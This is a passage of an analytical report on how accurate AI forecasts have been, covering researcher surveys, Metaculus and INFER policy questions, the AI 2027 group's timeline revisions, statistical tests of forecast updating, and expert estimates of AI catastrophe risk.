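The largest known miss in these surveys is about mathematics. Solving long-standing unsolved problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem" was a milestone in the 2023 and 2024 rounds but was not on the 2016 list. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 median forecast as 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, the median in December 2024 was about 2054.

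The expected date moved four years further away in just over a year of rapid progress, even though AI Impacts had found most milestone dates moving closer between 2022 and 2023. The shift may be noise, since different people answered in each round and four years is small relative to a thirty-year forecast. But it is also what one would expect if many respondents were using "about thirty years" to mean "very hard".

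In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The median forecast wait was about 17 times the actual one. The error is larger under the survey's definition, by which a milestone that a laboratory reached in September 2026 was already feasible a year earlier, only nine months after the researchers answered.

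Three groups had made forecasts that can be compared with this result, but they worded them differently. The last column therefore converts each forecast into a yearly chance, assuming that the chance is constant over the period.

| Who and when | What AI had to do | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Be able to solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2054 | 2.4% |
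| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | 4% up to 2030, then 7% |
| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | Solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% | About 10% |

The panel's 60% figure comes from Murphy and colleagues, and its 20% figure comes from Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which implies about 3% a year.

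The September result satisfies all three descriptions. The panel's was the easiest to meet, since substantial help to a human mathematician would have been enough, and the forecasters' was the hardest, because its deadline was only months away. The researchers' description is vaguer, since it uses the plural "problems" and gives the Millennium Prize only as an example. Even if it requires more than one solution, AI had probably met it by October, having solved hundreds of other open problems. A question that required the prize itself would still be open, because formal acceptance could, in Todd's view, take several years.

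The implied yearly chance roughly quadrupled over those 18 months, but the time left until the end of 2026 shrank, and the two changes cancelled out. At the constant rates in the table, the researchers' and the panel's forecasts each implied a chance of about 5% that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2026. In summer 2026 the forecasters also said 5%. All three forecasts would get a Brier score of about 0.90. On this question, forecasters looking a few months ahead did no better than researchers who had answered almost two years before the event.

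A single event can't show that a 5% forecast was unreasonable, but bad luck is a poor explanation here because so many other problems were solved within weeks of this one. Forecasters who had correctly judged AI's general ability at research mathematics would have expected it to be able to solve some famous problem, even if they couldn't say which.

Todd explains the mistake by saying that solving hard problems with known answers seemed very different from having new ideas. Panellists who gave low probabilities in 2025 argued similarly that success on Olympiad problems, which a talented student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, was little evidence that AI could solve problems that can occupy a whole career. Those who gave higher probabilities pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and to fast progress on the FrontierMath benchmark. The sceptics' distinction was sensible in 2025,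 and benchmark scores alone couldn't have refuted it.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But people tend to look up bold predictions after they succeed. The surveys are more useful evidence because Grace fixed the questions and collected the answers before anyone knew which milestones the experts would get wrong.

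## Forecasts about AI laws, government action and social effects

Most AI policy questions are about whether a government will do something by a deadline. A longer deadline changes the expected score even if forecasters know just as much as before.

Suppose a parliament that hasn't yet passed a certain law has a steady 10% chance of passing it each year. The chance that it passes the law within T years is 1 − 0.9^T. If nothing more can be known, a forecaster who knows this gives that probability, p, and has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p).

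| Deadline | Probability of yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 0.09 |
| 3 years | 27% | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 41% | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 65% | 0.23 |
| 20 years | 88% | 0.11 |

The score worsens until the probability reaches 50%, at about six and a half years, and then improves. The skill score is 0 throughout, because the forecaster does exactly as well as the base rate for each deadline.

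Following a single question over time doesn't remove the effect. On the five-year question, the forecaster starts at 41% and drops to 10% if the law still hasn't passed with a year left. If it doesn't pass by the deadline, the Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.01, although the forecaster has learned only that four years have gone by without the law passing. If it passes in the final year, the score worsens from 0.35 to 0.81. When most laws in a set fail to pass in time, forecasts will seem to improve as the deadline approaches.

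Forecasts on one real question followed this pattern closely. In June 2023, the Metaculus user dschwarz posted *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, a question about whether such a law would pass before 2026. The last column below is calculated from the November 2024 forecast, assuming that the chance of the law passing was the same each month.

| Date | Months left | Community forecast | Forecast at a steady monthly chance |
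|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2024 | 13.5 | 56% | 56% |
| End of August 2025 | 4 | 20% | 22% |
| Mid-October 2025 | 2.5 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 November 2025 | 2 | 15% | 11% |

The passage of time can explain almost all of the fall from 56% to 20%, regardless of how the question resolved. The last figure comes from a one-day rerun in which Metaculus weighted all forecasters equally, which may explain why it rose.

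In November 2024 the community also gave an 83% chance that such a law would pass before 2030. If both forecasts were calibrated, the five-year forecast had the better expected Brier score, at 0.14 versus 0.25 for the 14-month forecast.

The forecasts were less consistent across questions. In mid-October 2025, Metaculus showed 10% for the cybersecurity law but only 2% for any federal bill on AI regulation by the same date, even though a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models sounds like a kind of AI regulation. The detailed criteria may have differed, or the two questions may have attracted different forecasters.

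### Eight resolved policy questions

Several of the questions below come from INFER, a public forecasting platform that began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. RAND, a research organisation, later ran the platform and has since closed it. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes the original method. Crowds forecast specific near-term events well but struggle with the broad questions that matter to policymakers, so the centre wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tensions between the US and China, then broke them into indicators that a crowd could forecast over shorter periods, such as the level of trade. The platform could score forecasts of the indicators, but not the centre's judgement that those indicators would show which scenario was coming.

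The table covers INFER, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open questions about AI laws and chip controls that had fixed answer options, a published outcome and a crowd forecast. It isn't a complete list or a random sample, so the results shouldn't be generalised to AI policy as a whole. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive alone has 298 scored questions on AI and other subjects.

| Question | 7–9 months before | 5–6 months before | About 1 month before | Last forecast | Outcome |
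|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US export controls on AI in 2025 | 55% | 56% | 10% | 5% | No |
| US federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 4% | 1–2% | 1% | 1% | No |
| No new US controls on five Chinese chipmakers in 2021 | 64% | – | – | – | Yes |
| EU AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | – | – | – | 16% | No |
| EU AI Act regulates foundation models | – | – | – | 99% | Yes |
| European Parliament mandate for the AI Act by mid-June 2023 | – | – | – | 62% | Yes |
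| European Parliament passes rules on AI personhood | – | – | – | 25% | Yes |
| Joins US chip controls by 31 March 2023: Japan | – | – | – | 51% | Yes |
| The same: the Netherlands | – | – | – | 12% | Yes |
| The same: South Korea | – | – | – | 12% | No |
| The same: any other country | – | – | – | 8% | No |

None of these forecasts is known to have a horizon of a year or more. The three made seven to nine months ahead have an average Brier score of 0.14, and the ten last forecasts average 0.18. This comparison between different questions shows no loss of accuracy at longer horizons, but it is very weak evidence because two surprises, the Netherlands and AI personhood, account for three-quarters of the total error in the last forecasts, and the four answers about chip controls in 2023 came from a single question.

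The export-control forecast became much more accurate over time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered new controls on advanced chips, cloud computing or model weights from May to December 2025. The crowd's Brier score improved from 0.30 in May to 0.01 in early December. If the chance of new controls were the same each month and none had been introduced, a forecast of 55% in May would have fallen to about 40% by the end of July and 8% by early December. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd's forecast was still 56% at the end of July. Either news had made controls look more likely, or forecasters were slow to allow for the three months that had passed.

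New restrictions on China alone would not have counted, because controls aimed at a single country were excluded. The wording of the question about a federal law mattered even more. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 and bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* excluded that act because it covers content rather than AI systems or their development. If the act had counted, the crowd's 4% forecast from 1 May would have scored 0.92 instead of 0.002.

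Forecasters could reasonably treat any of several dates as the passage of the EU AI Act. Under the definition in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), the act passed on 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave final approval. The community's last prediction was 30 May. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. Someone who correctly expected final approval in May could therefore have been wrong on Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), which had a deadline of 25 May.

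The Good Judgment Open crowd still gave publication a 16% chance when that question closed, although nobody had yet signed the act. Only 40 people took part, compared with an average of 156 on the site's older questions, and some had probably entered a forecast months earlier and never updated it. Final forecasts that don't reflect the latest information are one reason accuracy can look poor even at very short horizons.

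The resolution rules may also partly explain the misses on allied chip controls. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of the following countries announce on or before 31 March* (2023), a country that adopted only some of the US measures counted as joining. Forecasters had to predict both what the Dutch government would announce and whether the organisers would count it.

Forecasts can also look accurate because the platform recorded them after the answer was clear. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban, and President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Metaculus' question *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) was still open that September, with the forecast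 at 0.1%. It was scheduled to run until June 2026, so almost all the forecasts in an average over the whole period could date from after the outcome was known.

### Whether policy forecasts fail like capability forecasts

Policy forecasts were too high on export controls in 2025 and too low on the Netherlands, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Eight questions are too few to establish that policy errors are less one-sided than capability errors, but there is a good reason to expect it. Many capability forecasts share an assumption about a growth rate, and an error in that rate compounds. Whether a government acts by a certain date depends more on particular votes and officials.

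Such decisions can move a forecast suddenly. New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, leaving the governor to sign or veto it. On Good Judgment Open's question *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the crowd's probability later rose from about 31% to 59% in a single day. A model that assumes a bill has the same chance of becoming law each month is a poor fit at that stage.

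Over longer periods, the two kinds of error may become linked, because faster AI progress can create more pressure to regulate. Professional forecasters at a Metaculus workshop saw a low chance of meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027, but thought an AI incident would raise it. Scoring that forecast fairly will require knowing how the workshop defined "meaningful" and whether the kind of incident the forecasters had in mind occurred.

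A larger test could use *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"*, in which Halawi, Zhang and colleagues released data from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER and two prediction markets. A researcher could select the AI policy questions before looking at their outcomes, then score each one at fixed times before its deadline. Questions that resolved yes early would have to stay in the sample, because removing them would favour forecasters who always expect governments to do nothing.

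### A test of forecasts about social change

Resolved questions about AI's effects on society are often too easy to be a good test of forecasting accuracy. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked, in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely*, whether such a disaster would be attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The last forecast was 0.5% and no such disaster happened, but someone who always predicts no disaster would have scored just as well. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and of public concern about technology in 2025 were a harder test, and they missed in opposite directions.

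The most relevant large, scored test of forecasts about social change did not cover AI. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports forecasts by 86 teams of scientists of US social trends for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The 12 measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. Teams received 39 months of past data and could use any method. In a second round six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data.

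The study compared the scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple baselines: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. In the first round, the scientists had no significant overall advantage over the public, although they did better on four of the 12 measures. They beat all three baselines on only one measure in the first round and on five in the second. On polarisation in the second round, however, the straight-line trend had about half the scientists' error.

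A shorter horizon could explain the improvement between rounds, but so could a change in teams, or the fact that forecasters had seen how the first months of the pandemic changed the data. Only one of the first round's top teams was among the second round's winners, so luck probably contributed a lot to who won.

One of the study's measures makes the scientists look worse than they were. It divides their average error by the average error of a one-month-ahead random walk on the historical data, so a score above 1 seems to mean that they did worse than assuming no change. But they were forecasting up to 12 months ahead. If a trend really is a random walk, the square-root rule means that a no-change forecast over 12 months would itself score about

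(√1 + √2 + … + √12) ÷ 12 = 2.4.

The comparison with baselines over the same months is fairer, but it still gives little reason to trust expert judgement over a simple trend for slow-moving social measures, even less than a year ahead. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

### Jobs and growth forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Forecasts of AI's economic effects will have a similar problem, because growth and employment usually change slowly too. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. The groups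 also expected a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, in line with an ageing population.

| Forecast | When it can be scored |
|---|---|
| Growth, labour force participation and wealth inequality in 2030 | From 2031, once official data are available |
| The same measures in 2050 | From 2051 |
| Slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | After 2030, if judges can agree on which happened |
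| The economy under each of those scenarios | Only for the scenario that happens |
| Effects of six proposed policies | Not directly, even if they become law |

The 2030 growth figures will be weak evidence of who understood AI. If even a good forecast of one year's growth is typically wrong by 2 percentage points, with normally distributed errors, then growth of exactly 2.5% in 2030 would favour a forecast of 2.5% over one of 2.0% by only about 1.03 to one. Averaging growth over five independent years raises the ratio to about 1.17. Revisions to the official data could easily matter as much.

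The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes prize-worthy books and controls robots that can help in any home. If AI met this description in research but not in robotics, judges would have to decide which scenario fits best overall.

Economists expected that in the rapid scenario, growth would be 3.5% and labour force participation would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed roughly half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Official statistics can eventually show whether participation fell to 55%, but not how much of the fall AI caused.

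Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, not because they expected different rates of AI progress. Knowing how capable AI is in 2030 would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved. The data needed to check the long-range forecasts won't exist until the 2050s.

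## How far long-range AI forecasts move before they resolve

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades, but forecasters revise their estimates in the meantime, and the revisions can reveal some kinds of error.

### How much a forecast should move

A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI will take over all AI research by the end of next year, and thinks a forthcoming report has an even chance of raising this to 60%. Even if the report would otherwise cut the estimate to zero, the two outcomes average 30%, so the estimate should already be at least 30%. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities that might replace it, so the expected revision is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

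The same property determines how large the revisions should be. Call the first forecast p₀, the later ones p₁, p₂ and so on, and let the last one be the outcome, 0 or 1. Because each forecast is the average of its possible successors,

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²].

Adding this up over all the revisions cancels everything except the first and last terms. The square of 0 or 1 is the same number, so the last term averages p₀, which leaves

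expected sum of squared revisions = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀).

A 10% forecast should therefore accumulate 0.09 in squared changes on average. If the answer comes all at once, the forecast drops to 0% nine times in ten, a squared change of 0.01, and jumps to 100% one time in ten, a squared change of 0.81. The average is 0.09, and it would be the same if the news came gradually.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build statistical tests on a version of this result that applies before the outcome is known. If the uncertainty left in a forecast p is measured as p(1 − p), the expected movement up to any date equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and makes two revisions of 10 points, each equally likely to go up or down. The movement is always 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Half the time, the forecast returns to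 50% and uncertainty hasn't fallen. The other half, it ends at 30% or 70%, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The average fall is therefore 0.02, equal to the movement.

Half of the perfectly rational forecasters in this example seem to have moved for no reason, so a single series of forecasts is weak evidence. A forecaster can also pass the test without being accurate. Someone who says 50% every year shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass until the question resolves.

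Failing the test doesn't always mean a forecaster updates badly, either. If events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen half the time, the movement averages 0.41 even if the forecaster responds sensibly to all the news. Small fluctuations also add up, so a crowd forecast that alternates daily between 10% and 12% would accumulate 0.09 of movement in 225 days without anyone learning anything.

Overreactions and underreactions can also cancel out in the total amount of movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who did both with AI news could show a normal total.

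In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Grilo measured how much forecasts moved in the second half of each question's life and found that they tended to be less accurate on questions where they had moved more. But a commenter pointed out that some questions produce more news, and Grilo agreed that such questions might be harder, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

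### The Metaculus dates for general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was posted on Metaculus in January 2020 and has since drawn about 1,800 forecasters. According to Asterisk, the AI must pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. A harder question about "general AI" followed in August 2020. It requires the AI to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. For both questions, the AI must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges.

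The table gives the community's median dates. The first two come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and the rest from Metaculus.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
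| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| Around June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November or early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier in three and a half years. If the 2020 forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance, they gave it about a 13% chance of arriving by January 2026. By mid-2023 that had risen to 50%, but the question was still open around June 2026, so the probability ended at zero. The squared changes from 13% to 50% and then to zero add up to 0.39, compared with an expected 0.11. This much movement isn't extremely unlikely for a rational forecaster. Half of all calibrated forecasts that reach 50% come true, so forecasts that start at 13% can reach 50% about a quarter of the time.

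The median date moved later between mid-2023 and mid-2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean forecasters made a mistake. The zero-revision rule applies to probabilities, not medians. As time passes without the event, the earliest dates are ruled out, so the median of the remaining dates moves later. If the chance is the same every year, the median moves later by exactly the time that has passed. The median wait was two and a half years in mid-2023 and close to two years in December 2024, July 2025, October 2025 and June 2026. At a constant yearly chance, an event with a median wait of two years has a 35% chance of not happening within three years, so forecasters could reasonably have kept saying "two years away" for that long.

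In February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 4 April 2030. The date then moved later by almost three years, but by late 2026 it had moved back to 15 April 2030. Linear interpolation between the quartiles Metaculus published over this period shows the chance of general AI by April 2030 falling from 50% to about 32%, then rising to 44% and back to 50%. The squared revisions total about 0.05, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. This pattern is consistent with overreaction, though half of the rational forecasters in the two-step example also showed it.

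The crowd's membership also changed. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 in late 2026, so around a fifth of the later group were new. Metaculus has reworded the question titles too. An older title was about an "artificial general intelligence system" becoming "publicly known of", while the current ones are about a "general" or "weakly general" AI system being "publicly announced". Some forecasters in 2020 may have had something more demanding in mind than the written criteria. If so, the 25-year shift overstates how much they changed their minds about AI.

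### Researchers and the expert panel

In the surveys of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for automating all occupations went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the sudden shift to earlier dates could be a response to that one very informative event.

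The median forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 survey and the next round, which is a modest change in probability. At a constant yearly chance, the 2022 median implies a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047, which the next round raised to 50%. The squared revision is 0.018, less than a tenth of the total a 37% forecast should accumulate before it resolves. The change is also hard to separate from differences between the people who answered each round.

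The LEAP panel avoids this problem because the same people answered twice, in summer 2025 and about nine months later in spring 2026. Both times, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

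The average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% moved by a point or less, 15% (about 40 people) went up by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) went down by more than a point. If up and down were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

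The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. If they keep moving towards the experts in later rounds, that will mean their revisions were predictable and they should have moved further in 2026.

The expert panel and Metaculus forecasters could both revise their forecasts impeccably from now on, and at least one group could still be badly wrong about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected most panellists to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, if they ever do so this century. The panel's definition differs from Metaculus', but the 20-year gap between the two groups' dates is still surprising.

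### How the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their minds

The best-documented individual revisions come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In that scenario, AI automates its own development during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its medians were later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. News articles later compared the 2027 date with the group's new medians, which made the change look larger than it was.

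*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists the median AGI dates forecast by two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's dates for 2018 and early 2020 are rough conversions from probabilities for 2040. The last row applies a shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

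| When forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
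| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both forecasts moved later during 2025, partly because very fast progress that had seemed possible didn't happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI would be completing eight-hour programming tasks by August. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but not that fast. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after discussing this with Greenblatt. Some of the shift also came from changes in the group's methods. Lifland moved his forecast later after the group corrected its model in July, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had.

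In April 2026 the group's forecasts moved earlier again. The task lengths METR measured were growing faster than the group had assumed, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the task length that an AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. By August, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). From then on the group's forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group had previously left this unclear, so some of the later changes may reflect a change in what it was forecasting.

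The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028.

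The group's grades for its own scenario also changed, from about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026 to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. But the February analysis, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, gave figures from 58% to 84% depending on the averaging method, so the increase is no larger than the difference between averaging methods.

Individual grades varied much more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The task length that METR measures was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had intended to publish.

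The prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research got the worst grade. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure was at only 17% of the predicted level and argued that it mattered more than benchmark scores or data centres. Yet by November the group estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Both figures rest on uncertain estimates. At the low end of METR's range, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

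### Whether anyone could have predicted the revisions

A long run of revisions in one direction can come from a single surprise. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that larger language models would lead to AGI within 15 years, and thought AGI would otherwise take until at least 2050. If the models kept improving, that 10% might climb in small steps to 90%, and the expected date would get earlier at every step. A calibrated forecast can rise from 10% to 90% in up to one case in nine, so the forecaster may have been calibrated even though the revisions look like years of underestimation.

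The dates forecast by Metaculus, the surveyed researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved earlier between 2020 and 2024, probably mainly because language models improved. Their agreement is therefore closer to one observation than four, just as linked questions give few independent tests.

Bias would appear as a pattern that someone could have used to predict revisions, such as each revision tending to go the same way as the last. Lifland's median moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three times in 2026, so it changed direction at two of nine opportunities. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would happen 9% of the time. Kokotajlo's median changed direction at two of ten opportunities, and two or fewer changes would happen 5% of the time under the same assumption.

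This hints that both adjust too slowly, but they share a model and discuss the same evidence, so their two records are almost the same test. Medians also don't have to move earlier as often as they move later. A forecaster waiting for a breakthrough might reasonably move the median slightly later several times, then much earlier once.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that forecasters were slow to update, describing many of November's revisions as "people fixing their failure to update previously". On this view, METR's findings shouldn't have surprised anyone, because AI companies had already been describing a faster internal pace. The argument is good against forecasters who had ignored the companies, but weaker against those who had doubted them because companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to a breakthrough. For those doubters, METR's findings were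 new, independent evidence.

No simple correction would have worked throughout. Moving every date earlier would have anticipated Lifland's revisions from 2021 to early 2025 and again in 2026, but not those in the second half of 2025. Forecasts on resolved questions also erred in both directions. Most of the misses Todd recorded were too low, but *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 Rethink Priorities study, found weak evidence of errors in the opposite direction.

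A proper test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to new revisions by many forecasters. If 70% of revisions truly went in the same direction as the previous one, a study would need about 47 revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern. One person revising a forecast every quarter would take almost 12 years to make that many.

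## What the record implies for estimates of AI risk decades ahead

Nearly all scored AI forecasts had horizons under five years, and most were about what AI systems can do. An estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 covers about 75 years and concerns an event that has never happened. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores supports such an estimate only if the forecaster's skill carries over to a much longer horizon, a different subject, a far rarer event and forecasting without feedback.

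The evidence on longer horizons is thin, and little of it is about AI. In the 25-year study of world politics, experts still beat the base rate at the end, comfortably on nuclear weapons and barely on borders. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) notes that most assessments of technology forecasts cover only three to five years. It describes one exception, in which researchers predicted in 1981 whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen. By 2011, 13 of the predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in 20. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, nine forecasters rated the effectiveness of long-term AI forecasting as an important question but the least feasible on the list to study.

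The change of subject from AI progress to AI risk may matter more than the extra time. Predicting benchmark scores takes knowledge of model training, spending and the tests. A risk estimate also depends on what goals an AI would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how governments would respond. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had no detectable link with their beliefs about risk by 2100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare trusting a risk estimate because of the forecaster's record on other questions to trusting a good election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. That comparison is too harsh, because AI has to be capable before it can be very dangerous, so skill at predicting capability helps with part of the risk estimate,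 though only part.

Rare events are also a poor test of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck swamps the difference between them. Suppose instead that they forecast the same events, all with a true probability p below the floor, ε. The better forecaster's expected lead in log score on each question is

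p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over all p from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, and the variance of the lead is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which takes

n = 1.645² × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε

questions, or about 1,100 for a floor of 1%. A tournament could ask that many questions about rare events. But they would have to be about things like earthquakes and bank failures, and the results might not carry over to AI.

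Forecasters can't practise on questions that take 75 years to resolve. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suspects that people who do well on short-range questions acquire habits, such as expecting slow change, that may fail over decades. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe. If that is the chance each year, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who says 2% for as long as no catastrophe has happened. The chance of going 34 years without one is about 50%.

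### What the expert panel said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's estimates from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The main question was about AI causing a catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Panellists answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

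| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

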